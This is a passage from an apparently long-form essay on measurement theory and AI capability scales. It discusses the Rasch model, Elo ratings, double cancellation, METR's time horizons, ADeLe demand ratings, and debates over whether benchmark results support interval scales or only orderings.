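| −1 | 38% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 88% |

The gap between the weakest and strongest models is 1 in log-odds on the shallow item and 4 on the steep one. The two curves also cross at a capability of 0, so the shallow item is easier than the steep one for the weakest model and harder for the strongest. This violates independence, so no choice of f can make the table additive. Logistic curves with different slopes always cross, as those of ARC-AGI and WeirdML do at an ECI of 145.4. The crossing is visible in a set of results only if the set includes models on both sides of it.

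Someone who prefers unequal slopes can reasonably reply that a failure of additivity doesn't prove that no interval scale exists, since Narens and Luce describe many non-additive structures that have one. But they then have to say how capability, difficulty and slope combine, and find tests of that rule that the results could fail. A good overall fit to a chosen curve is weaker evidence, because it tests the rule and the curve together.

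### Elo ratings and multiplicative scales

Some leaderboards rank chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. They commonly turn these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength s:

probability that i beats j = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

The odds that i beats j are sᵢ / sⱼ, and the log-odds are ln sᵢ − ln sⱼ. This is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of an item. Elo ratings, which come from chess, put the same strengths on a logarithmic scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

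Competitors can have a clear order without fitting this model. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. Elo ratings imply that A beats C 69% of the time. If A actually beats C 95% of the time, the order is still obvious, but no Elo ratings reproduce all three results. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, proved that Elo fails to recover the order in some simple games that have one. Their alternative rating system also predicted the results of real games significantly better.

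Even when results fit perfectly, no cancellation test can determine whether an additive or a multiplicative scale is the right one. Ratings of 1000, 1400 and 1800 have equal gaps. The corresponding strengths of 1, 10 and 100 have gaps of 9 and 90, but they predict exactly the same results. Taking exponentials of an additive scale always gives a multiplicative scale that represents the same order. Narens and Luce treat the two as equivalent, and note that psychologists and economists usually add where physicists usually multiply. The uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has decided that the numbers should add.

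In physics, a quantity's links to other quantities often determine how numbers are assigned to it. Narens and Luce give the example of velocities in relativity. One could assign them numbers that add, but light would then have an infinite value, and velocity would no longer be distance divided by time. Physicists keep velocity as distance divided by time and accept a more complicated rule for combining velocities. Capability has no comparable established link, although joining tasks end to end has been one candidate.

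### Whether a Rasch fit is conjoint measurement

Conjoint measurement was designed for orderings without random error, but test answers are noisy. Perline and colleagues argued that the Rasch model solves this problem, because it is additive and statisticians can test how well it fits. To check the conditions of conjoint measurement directly, they needed the probability that each person passes each item. A person's repeated answers to the same question wouldn't be independent, so they grouped people by total score and used the share of each group that passed each item. As they acknowledged, only the Rasch model justifies this grouping, so they partly assumed what they were testing.

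Perline and colleagues tested double cancellation on two sets of data. One recorded nine yes-or-no facts about 490 released convicts, such as whether they had a history of drug use. The other contained intelligence-test results from 1,094 Danish military recruits, which Rasch had thought his model described satisfactorily. In the direction where double cancellation can fail, it failed in 24% of the testable cases for the convicts and 11% for the recruits. An earlier experiment on loudness had found violation rates between 0.2% and 2.6%. Some violations come from chance, since the groups had between 10 and 133 members, but the researchers had no way to calculate how many.

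The convict data also show why an overall fit statistic isn't enough. By that measure the Rasch model's fit was good, even "too good", but a closer check found that the difficulty of six of the nine items changed with the ability of the group. The results also give the Rasch model some support. A computer searched for the increasing function that made each data set as nearly additive as possible, without assuming a logistic curve. The resulting abilities correlated at 0.997 and 0.990 with those from the Rasch model, so the logistic curve was close to the best available, even where additivity was doubtful.

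The dispute that followed was largely about what counts as an observation. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, agreed that parallel Rasch curves have additive structure, but pointed out that the ordering conditions apply to expected success rates, which can't be observed when a person answers an item only once. They concluded that psychologists have to assume a latent trait first and then test that assumption together with the others by checking their predictions. Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, insisted on testing separately whether the trait is quantitative.

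Kyngdon later objected that the Rasch model does not map any genuine set of empirical relations onto numbers. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) concedes that fitting the model does not automatically achieve conjoint measurement. It argues that the model could do so in principle, depending on what counts as an empirical relation, which is an unsettled philosophical question. Vessonen argues in *The Complementarity of Psychometrics and the Representational Theory of Measurement* that the theorems establish what follows if certain conditions hold, and that psychometric methods can supply evidence about whether they do.

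Language models make this problem much easier. A researcher can give a model the same question 40 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and count the successes. The researcher doesn't have to group similar test-takers, and can estimate the success rate as precisely as needed by adding runs. Philosophers may still ask whether these rates count as an "empirical relation", but researchers can at least observe and order them.

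### What language-model results show so far

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, collected data of this kind for Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a method for finding questions that a model passes about half the time. They made separate scales for refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following constrained instructions and resisting sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user who is wrong. They had nine open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters attempt every question 40 times, and kept the questions that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time. This left between 183 and 416 questions per scale. They chose the Rasch model over versions with more parameters because of its specific objectivity.

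They then removed each of the nine models in turn and fitted the scale again. Under the Rasch model, the question difficulties should stay the same apart from sampling error and a shift of the whole scale. The order of the questions hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.978. Typical difficulties moved by only 0.08 to 0.12 log-odds, and no removed model's estimated ability changed by more than 0.082. The scale is quite stable for practical purposes, but the typical difficulty shifts were 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as sampling error would produce if the Rasch model were exactly true.

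Other results show larger departures. On questions aimed at a particular model's 50% level, the Rasch predictions typically missed the observed pass rate by 14 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model and the scale, while sampling error with 40 attempts would account for about 8. The choice of questions also mattered for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Its estimated ability to resist sycophancy was 2.96 (standard error 0.02) when Wang and colleagues used the full set of questions plus 50 new ones, and 2.35 (standard error 0.04) when they used an adaptively chosen subset plus the same new ones. This model was above the range of the nine reference models, and a scale is most likely to be inaccurate there.

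These errors could arise because the data aren't additive or because the response curve is wrong. A double-cancellation test could help separate the two, because it doesn't depend on the curve. The largest of the four scales, with nine models and 416 questions, provides about a billion three-by-three tables for the test. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested double cancellation on language-model results. This fits Perrier's observation that AI evaluation rarely engages with modern measurement theory.

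Further evidence counts against independence. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two models with 70 billion parameters differed by only seven correct answers overall, but one was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction. If these differences are not sampling error, no additive scale can cover both tasks, because each model beats the other on one of them.

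Two smaller models differed by 17 correct answers overall. In a task about humorous misspellings of names, one led by about 30 percentage points when the correct option was A, and the other led by about 35 when the correct option was C. This reversal probably has little to do with understanding jokes. In a separate experiment on 18 models, Luo and colleagues found that such patterns were stronger when they scored the letter of the chosen option than when they scored its text. Scoring the text might therefore remove some violations of independence while keeping all the questions.

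### Discarding items that do not fit

When better scoring doesn't help, researchers usually drop the items that misfit. This is the main drawback of requiring additive structure. If a benchmark tests both adjective order and logical deduction, dropping one of them may leave a scale that passes every test of additivity but measures less of what people mean by capability. A broad index such as the ECI would lose many of its benchmarks if they all had to have the same slope.

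The Rasch school treats a question that doesn't fit the model as a fault in the test, not as evidence against the scale. Sometimes this is right. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* uses the Rasch model to find questions that are likely to be invalid. Under the Rasch model, language models that do well on the other questions should be more likely to get any given question right, so a question that strong language models tend to miss and weak ones tend to pass may have a wrong answer key. But a question can also misfit because it tests an unusual skill that matters. The statistics can flag both kinds of question, so someone has to read the flagged questions to tell which kind they are.

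The statistician Harvey Goldstein objected that Rasch practitioners alter the data to suit the model. Linacre and Fisher reply in *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement* that the leftover data may be puzzling and worth thinking about, but "do not impede us from making progress." This is a fair defence of setting some items aside, but a less convincing one of the scale, because items chosen for their fit will fit. A better test would be to fix the rule for choosing items, then check whether new items chosen by that rule, and new language models, still satisfy independence and double cancellation. Tymms writes in *The Assessment Revolution that has passed England by* that criticism led some to reject the Rasch model, and that its open development in England stopped in the 1980s.

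*In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement* proposes a more radical reply. Researchers could define an ideal attribute as quantitative and use a Rasch analysis to measure it. This avoids the objection, because no data could then show that the attribute lacks equal intervals. But the equal intervals would again be stipulated, as they are in the ECI, and the reason for preferring additive structure was to avoid stipulating them.

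## Fixing task difficulty in advance by human time or rated demands

The ECI and the Rasch model estimate task difficulty from the tested models' results, so a task's estimated difficulty can change when results from new models are added. The scale's unit also has no meaning outside the fit, so few people could say what a gain of ten ECI points would let a model do.

Some researchers therefore measure a task's difficulty before any model attempts it, then find the difficulty at which a model starts to fail. METR, a research non-profit, measures difficulty by how long skilled people need for the task. In ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), a collection of test questions, each question is rated for how much reasoning, knowledge and so on it demands. People can understand both units without knowing how any model performed, but equal steps in either unit might still not be equal steps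 in capability.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* to express AI capability in human terms. A model with a horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The two hours describe the difficulty of the tasks, and the model usually works several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

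METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on each task, asking them to work as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which averages their logarithms, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate, usually from an expert. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of tasks have such estimates.

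Each model then attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

P = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task and P is the model's chance of success. Fitting the equation gives the horizon h and the slope α. This is the ECI's equation with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. METR measures t before the fit.

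When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, which gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/α)

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR's corrected estimate of h is 719 minutes and the slope is about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. With a slope of 1, it would be three hours.

Tasks that take people a similar amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at every task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

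METR fits each model separately, so a new model's release can't change older models' horizons, though it can change their ECIs. But separate slopes allow two models' curves to cross. Suppose one model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and a slope of 0.5, and another has a 50% horizon of five hours and a slope of 1. Their 80% horizons are 37.5 minutes and 75 minutes, respectively, so which model is ahead depends on the chosen success rate. METR (2026) reported in March that a single slope for all models predicted held-out results best. With a shared slope, the curves no longer cross, and the equation has the additive form of the Rasch model.

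### The task suite and the latest estimates

METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January from 170 to 228 tasks and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. It has 66 very short software actions, 157 longer software and research tasks, and 5 open-ended machine-learning problems. The shortest tasks take people about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. METR estimates that 31 tasks take eight hours or more, but it had people's actual times for only five of them.

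| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

All but the last row are January estimates. In March METR removed a penalty that had made its fitted curves too shallow, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 320 minutes to 293. The Claude Opus 4.6 estimate was made after the correction, and its interval comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because there are few very long tasks and many of their human times are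 guesses.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. It published its next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

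Results on the open-ended tasks suggest that difficulty doesn't depend only on how long a task takes a person. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A task that calls for judgement may be much harder for a model than a coding task that takes a person the same time.

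### How errors in human time affect the gaps

Human time is an uncertain measure even for ordinary software tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and that 80% of its expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Because the tasks recorded as longest probably include many overestimates, correcting for this noise would tend to shorten the longest horizons. One correction method reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, although METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

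Some errors would leave the gaps between models unchanged. If METR had recorded every task as taking twice its true time, every horizon would also be doubled. On a logarithmic scale, this adds the same amount to each model's score and only moves the zero. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found this pattern when reanalysing METR's data. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed their doubling time by more than 10%.

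An error that grows with task length is more serious. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals. Suppose the professionals who did the longest tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the short ones. A task recorded at 16 hours would then have taken the slower group 32 hours, so the logarithmic scale would understate the longest tasks by one doubling. Human time gives consistent steps only if the people timed are equally able at every task length.

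The choice of tasks can also change the gaps between models, even when difficulty is measured in advance. In METR's original suite, GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, a gap of about four doublings. In Time Horizon 1.1, the estimates were 214 and 3.6 minutes, a gap of nearly six doublings. Random variation between runs may explain part of the change, and METR also switched to new testing software, but METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

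Fitting a logistic curve can also lower a model's score when its performance improves. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, and the curve could fit those failures only by falling slowly, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. This makes the horizon a poor guide to small differences, though METR found a substantial drop of this kind only for Claude Opus 4.6, the model then closest to the limit of the suite.

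### Equal multiples of time and equal steps of difficulty

METR's equation implies that doubling a task's length always makes it harder by the same amount. Every doubling lowers a model's log-odds of success by α times ln 2, whether the task goes from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. Researchers can test this assumption.

Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption using results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They replaced log t in the equation with a flexible curve, f(log t), whose slope could vary as long as the curve never fell. If the assumption were right, the best curve would be a straight line. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

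They checked the result by predicting performance on families of tasks left out of the fit. The flexible curve did better than the straight line on all twelve accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where the flat stretch should matter most.

Nguyen and Fithian measured difficulty with a version of the Rasch model, so their comparison is between two proposed sets of equal steps. Someone who rejects the logistic curve need not accept that a tenfold increase has equal value everywhere outside the flat stretch. But the flat stretch would remain with any other response curve, because it means that models succeed about as often on 20-minute tasks as on 3-minute tasks.

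Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with the abilities from their Rasch-type model, without converting the abilities into human time. After a change of zero and unit, the abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996. Their own improved time horizons matched METR's less closely. They suggest that METR's method may be inadvertently estimating Rasch ability. If so, the equal steps on METR's scale come largely from the logistic curve, as they do in the ECI, and the human times mainly serve as readable labels.

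The roughly straight line may not continue beyond the 30 hours covered by these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it could flatten again or become unusually steep for longer tasks. A horizon of a working week, which is longer than 30 hours, depends on that part of the relationship.

### Hours or doublings

Time has a true zero, so a ten-hour horizon is twice as long as a five-hour one, but a model with the longer horizon may not be twice as capable.

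Claude Opus 4.5 has a corrected horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, has one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute increase between them would be a bigger advance than all progress from the first computers to the best models of late 2025, which would amount to 293 minutes.

The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 used in this example is uncertain. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and excluding them lowers the horizon to 431 minutes, which would make the step much smaller than all earlier progress. The step is also smaller with 80% horizons, at about 40% of all earlier progress. But any doubling leads to the same conclusion, because it adds as many minutes as all earlier progress did. If horizons double every few months, each doubling period must bring as much progress as all of earlier history.

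Taking logarithms avoids this conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5 is a little over six doublings above GPT-4, which has a horizon of about 4 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings above Claude Opus 4.5, a gap about a fifth as large, which is still a large step for an update but a more believable one.

There is also an argument from human psychology for using logarithms. Psychometricians often describe how long people take on test questions with a lognormal model:

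ln T = b − a + noise

T is the time a person takes, b is higher for more demanding tasks, and a is higher for more able or faster people. Adding a fixed amount to b multiplies the time by a fixed factor. If each step up in difficulty triples the time, tasks at four successive steps might take 10, 30, 90 and 270 minutes. A model that climbs one step a year would then triple its time horizon every year. Exponential growth in time horizons might therefore reflect how human working time rises with difficulty, while capability grows linearly.

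METR's data are consistent with part of this picture. The times different people take on the same task fit a lognormal distribution reasonably well. METR's staff completed tasks from their own codebase about ten times as fast as outside contractors. Few people would call the staff ten times as capable, although part of the difference must come from their already knowing the code.

These facts show that human times vary multiplicatively, but not that equal steps in b are equal steps in difficulty. Psychometricians usually treat b as a measure of how much time a question takes, and estimate the question's difficulty separately, using the share of people who get it right. A long set of easy sums can take more time than a short puzzle that most people can't solve.

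Models' results can't settle the choice between hours and doublings either, just as game results can't settle the one between Elo ratings and the strengths behind them. METR's equation can also take the form

P = h^α / (h^α + t^α)

which contains no logarithms and makes exactly the same predictions. Logarithms do have the advantage that equal gaps correspond to equal changes in log-odds, as they do in the ECI. That makes doublings a sensible unit for anyone who already accepts log-odds as the measure of capability, but it gives no independent reason to accept them.

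### Time as the cost of labour

A defender of hours can reply that employers pay for time. If a model can do a job that would take a contractor eight hours, it can replace twice as much paid work as a model that can do a four-hour job. On this view, the horizon measures economic usefulness, so a rise from 293 to 719 minutes means that usefulness rose by the same proportion, whether or not intelligence did.

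The reply works best for a single task that a customer would otherwise pay someone to do. Across a whole economy, the value of a longer horizon depends on how much work comes in tasks of each length. Going from a horizon of one week to two might add little if most paid work consists of short tasks, but a great deal if all other work has to wait for a few long tasks. Someone also has to check the work of a model that fails half the time, and the effort this takes can vary from task to task.

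METR's definition of a task also separates a model's horizon from the total amount of work it can do. For METR, a long task is one whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because people could divide them up and solve them in parallel. A model with a one-hour horizon could therefore do thousands of hours of useful work without its horizon rising.

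METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a professional's daily job. Its contractors came to the tasks with little background, like new hires, and an employee who already knows the project would often be faster. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that models do worse on messier work. It calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty for models, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

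In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used models' ECIs to estimate their 80% horizons on METR's scale. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would only move the zero of a logarithmic scale. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, so a doubling on METR's tasks doesn't correspond to a doubling on OpenAI's.

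Doubling times also vary among more formal tests. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and software were all between 50 and 200 minutes, but doubling times ranged from two to six months. Human time provides a common unit for the results, but a doubling need not represent the same gain in each field.

### Rating what each question demands

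ADeLe separates the sources of difficulty that human time combines into one number. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They wanted to predict whether a model would solve a particular question, which an average score can't do. DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a mathematics competition, for instance, is the same whether the next problem is easy or very hard.

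ADeLe rates each question on 18 dimensions. Eleven are cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five are areas of knowledge. The last two are atypicality, which is higher for questions unlike those a model probably saw in training, and volume, which is higher when a question combines many small tasks. For example, a question with ten simple additions that all have to be right is harder than a question with one, but it demands the same level of quantitative reasoning, so ADeLe records the difference under volume. A separate rating from 0 to 100 describes how hard the answer is to guess.

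Each of the 18 dimensions has a rubric with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+, and each level has a description and three example questions. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the levels with a classic test of whether someone understands false beliefs. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the person taking the test is asked where Sally will look for it. This question might be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

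A language model applies the rubrics, because people could not rate all 16,108 questions on 18 dimensions by hand, which takes 289,944 ratings. Zhou and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ones and found good agreement. Ratings on different dimensions correlated only moderately, which suggests that the rubrics measure different kinds of demand.

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one dimension by plotting its success rate against the demand level. This "characteristic curve" usually falls as the demand rises, and the ability is the level at which it crosses 50%. If a model solves 70% of questions at level 3 and 30% at level 4, its ability is about 3.5. Failures caused by other demands would distort the curve, so they restrict which questions are used for each curve. Repeating this for every dimension gives 18 ability scores, none of which depends on how other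 models performed.

Across the 15 language models tested with this method, knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better in logical and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, in understanding minds. A single time horizon could not have separated these effects.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a predictor that takes a question's demand levels and estimates whether a given model will answer correctly. It outperformed predictors built from embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) or by fine-tuning a language model. The advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks absent from its training data, which is good evidence that the ratings capture something about difficulty that carries over to new tests. By comparison, difficulties estimated from one set of models and benchmarks give no information about a new question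 until models have tried it.

### Whether the demand levels form a ratio scale

Zhou and colleagues describe their levels as points on ratio scales that run from zero upwards without limit. On such a scale, a demand of 4 would be twice a demand of 2. But they also say that the rubrics only put examples in order, with each level more demanding than the one below. A rater can use these examples to choose between level 3 and level 4 for a question, but not to check that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 1 to 2.

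The zero is the better-supported part of the claim. Some questions require no quantitative reasoning, so zero is not an arbitrary point. But a true zero isn't enough for a ratio scale. The Beaufort scale of wind has one, because force 0 means calm air, but the wind at force 8 blows nearly three times as fast as at force 4, not twice as fast. Meteorologists know this because they can measure wind speed directly. ADeLe has no separate measure of reasoning demand to check its levels against.

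Rubrics that only order the levels are equally consistent with different spacings between them. Suppose three models' success curves cross 50% halfway between levels 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. Their abilities are 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, with equal gaps. If we relabel the four levels 1, 2, 4 and 8, the descriptions and the order of the questions stay the same, but the abilities become 1.5, 3 and 6, and the second gap is twice the first.

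Accurate predictions don't show which spacing is right. A decision tree, which predicts by comparing each demand with a threshold, would make the same predictions with either set of labels. A logistic curve might fit one spacing better than another, but equal steps would then depend on the choice of curve, as they do in the latent-trait view.

The scales have no upper limit in principle, but the rubrics put everything from 5 upwards into one category. Two models that can both handle most questions in that category would differ only in how many they solve, and the estimated gap between their abilities would depend on the fitted curve or on the mix of questions above level 5. New rubrics could add higher levels, but whoever wrote them would again have to decide how far apart to place the levels.

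Many of the predictions that Zhou and colleagues want to make depend only on the order of the levels, so they don't require a decision about the spacing between them. In one of their examples, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four dimensions, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same dimensions. They predict failure because the model's ability on the second dimension is 2 and the question demands 4. Relabelling the levels with different numbers in the same order would give the same prediction.

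## Accepting that benchmark results give only an order

Some researchers think capability scores should not be taken to measure how far apart models are. In August 2026 Lewis argued for this view in detail in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. He accepts that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but denies that the ECI, time horizons or any other existing measure shows by how much.

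### From a score to a trait to a capability

According to Lewis, judging capability from a benchmark takes two inferences. The first is from the score to the trait that the benchmark tests, such as skill at answering mathematics questions. The second is from that trait to the capability people care about, such as skill at mathematics. The first inference is weaker when the test is noisy, and the second is weaker when the trait is only a rough proxy for the capability.

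Suppose three people score 6, 4 and 3 out of 10 on a mathematics test. We can reasonably conclude that the first is probably better at mathematics than the second, but it would be absurd to conclude that she is 50% better, or that her lead over the second is twice the second's lead over the third. Lewis thinks that order carries over as long as each link is a positive correlation, but that gaps carry over only if each link is close to an exact law.

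Sprinting comes close to meeting this standard. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional, because short-distance speed is nearly what people mean by being fast. Running speed helps in football too, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football. Speed has a true zero and equal units, but measuring players' speed doesn't produce a scale of footballing ability with either property.

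Even if better models always score higher, the size of a score gap may not reflect how much the improvement matters. For an autopilot, going from 99% to 99.9% correct control inputs may matter more than all earlier gains, since it cuts errors tenfold. For a system that looks for scientific breakthroughs, going from a 0% to a 1% success rate may matter most, because later gains only reduce the number of attempts per breakthrough.

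Lewis's condition for order is slightly too weak, because two positive correlations don't always combine into a third. If scores correlate at 0.5 with the trait, and the trait correlates at 0.5 with the capability, the correlation between scores and capability could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. It could be negative if, for example, developers raised test scores by training that made their models worse at other work. If the errors in the two links are unrelated, the overall correlation r is the product of the two, which is 0.25. For two models picked at random, and normally distributed quantities,

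chance that the higher scorer is more capable = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The chance that two models keep their order is 58% when both links are 0.5, and 80% when both are 0.9. Loose links therefore don't guarantee that order is preserved, though the chance is much higher for two models whose scores are far apart.

Measuring the trait better wouldn't by itself give an interval scale for the capability. Lewis grants that someone might build a set of benchmarks that fits the Rasch model, where equal steps are equal changes in the log-odds of a correct answer. But a language model that beats another on a coding benchmark at odds of 1,000 to 1 needn't be 1,000 times better at coding, and equal steps in log-odds needn't be equal steps in coding ability either. Chess ratings largely avoid this problem because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning games. One could likewise define capability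 as the tendency to answer benchmark questions correctly, but few people who ask how fast AI is improving mean only that.

### When even the order is doubtful

Perrier warns that the theoretical basis for ordering AI attributes can itself be tenuous. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, whose hardest problems are in Tier 4. One of Google's Gemini 3 models solved about 40% of Tiers 1–3 and 20% of Tier 4, and another solved about 60% of Tiers 1–3 and 5% of Tier 4. The second model has the higher weighted average unless Tier 4 counts for more than 57% of the total, and the results don't determine how much Tier 4 should count.

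Lizka therefore treats most benchmarks as loose or partial orderings, in which some pairs of models have no definite order. This is a weaker claim than a full ranking, but it fits such cases better.

### Michell's charge against psychometrics

Lewis's doubts about gaps have a long history in psychology. Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, distinguished two tasks required to measure an ability. The scientific task is to find out whether the ability is a quantity, meaning that its levels stand in numerical relations to each other. The instrumental task is to design a procedure for estimating those relations. He argued that psychometricians had gone straight to the instrumental task without ever seriously testing whether any ability, personality trait or attitude is a quantity.

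Scientists often leave hypotheses untested. Michell called psychometrics "pathological" because he thought the field also disguised its failure to test whether the attributes it studies are quantities. He blamed Stevens's definition of measurement as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to a rule. Under this definition, anyone with a scoring rule is already measuring, so no one asks whether the attribute is a quantity. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, added that the usual psychometrics curriculum leaves out the mathematical theory of measurement, which would help students ask that question.

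Borsboom and Mellenbergh conceded part of this. Classical test theory, the older approach to test scores, defines a person's true score as the average over endless repetitions of the test, so no data could contradict the theory. They also agreed that psychologists often add up item scores without justification. But they argued that the charge doesn't apply to item response theory, because its models make predictions that can fail, and researchers often reject the models. Each test of a model checks several assumptions together: that the trait is a quantity, that there is only one trait, and that the response curve has the right shape. Borsboom and Mellenbergh replied that no science tests a hypothesis in isolation.

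They also denied that additive structure is the right test. Some very intelligent people might look for a more complicated answer to an exam question than the examiner wanted. That question could then be harder than another for them but easier for everyone else, which would violate additivity even if intelligence were a real quantity.

In his answer, Michell examined the explanations in six textbooks for a model's failure to fit. These include multiple traits, unequal slopes and dependence between questions, but never the possibility that the trait isn't a quantity. He also argued that a good fit is weak evidence that a trait is a quantity. He had once written attitude statements whose meanings had only an order, and people's responses to them fitted an item response model almost perfectly. Other researchers had found that the Rasch model fits tasks based on Piaget's stages of child development,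 which are ordered but not quantitative.

Michell's most troubling argument is that item response models give distances between test-takers only when answers vary randomly, and only by assuming what form that randomness takes. If each test-taker instead solved every question below a certain difficulty and failed every question above it, someone who solved all ten questions on a test would be better than someone who solved only the nine easiest, but the results wouldn't show how much better. It seems odd that a scale should lose its equal intervals as the test becomes more precise.

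Lewis suggests that one could reply that a test with less randomness may be less informative, because a strict pass or fail carries one bit of information while a success rate carries more. This reply works only if the randomness reflects ability rather than noise in the test. For language models, some of the randomness comes from a setting that developers can change to make a model's answers nearly identical from one run to the next. This pushes the success rate on each question towards 0% or 100%, so the log-odds on single questions change a great deal, although few people would say that the model's capability had changed as much.

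Item response models can fail to fit the data, so using one is more than assigning numbers by a rule. But the ECI's good fit to benchmark scores doesn't show whether capability has equal intervals or only an order.

### Whether capability itself has only an order

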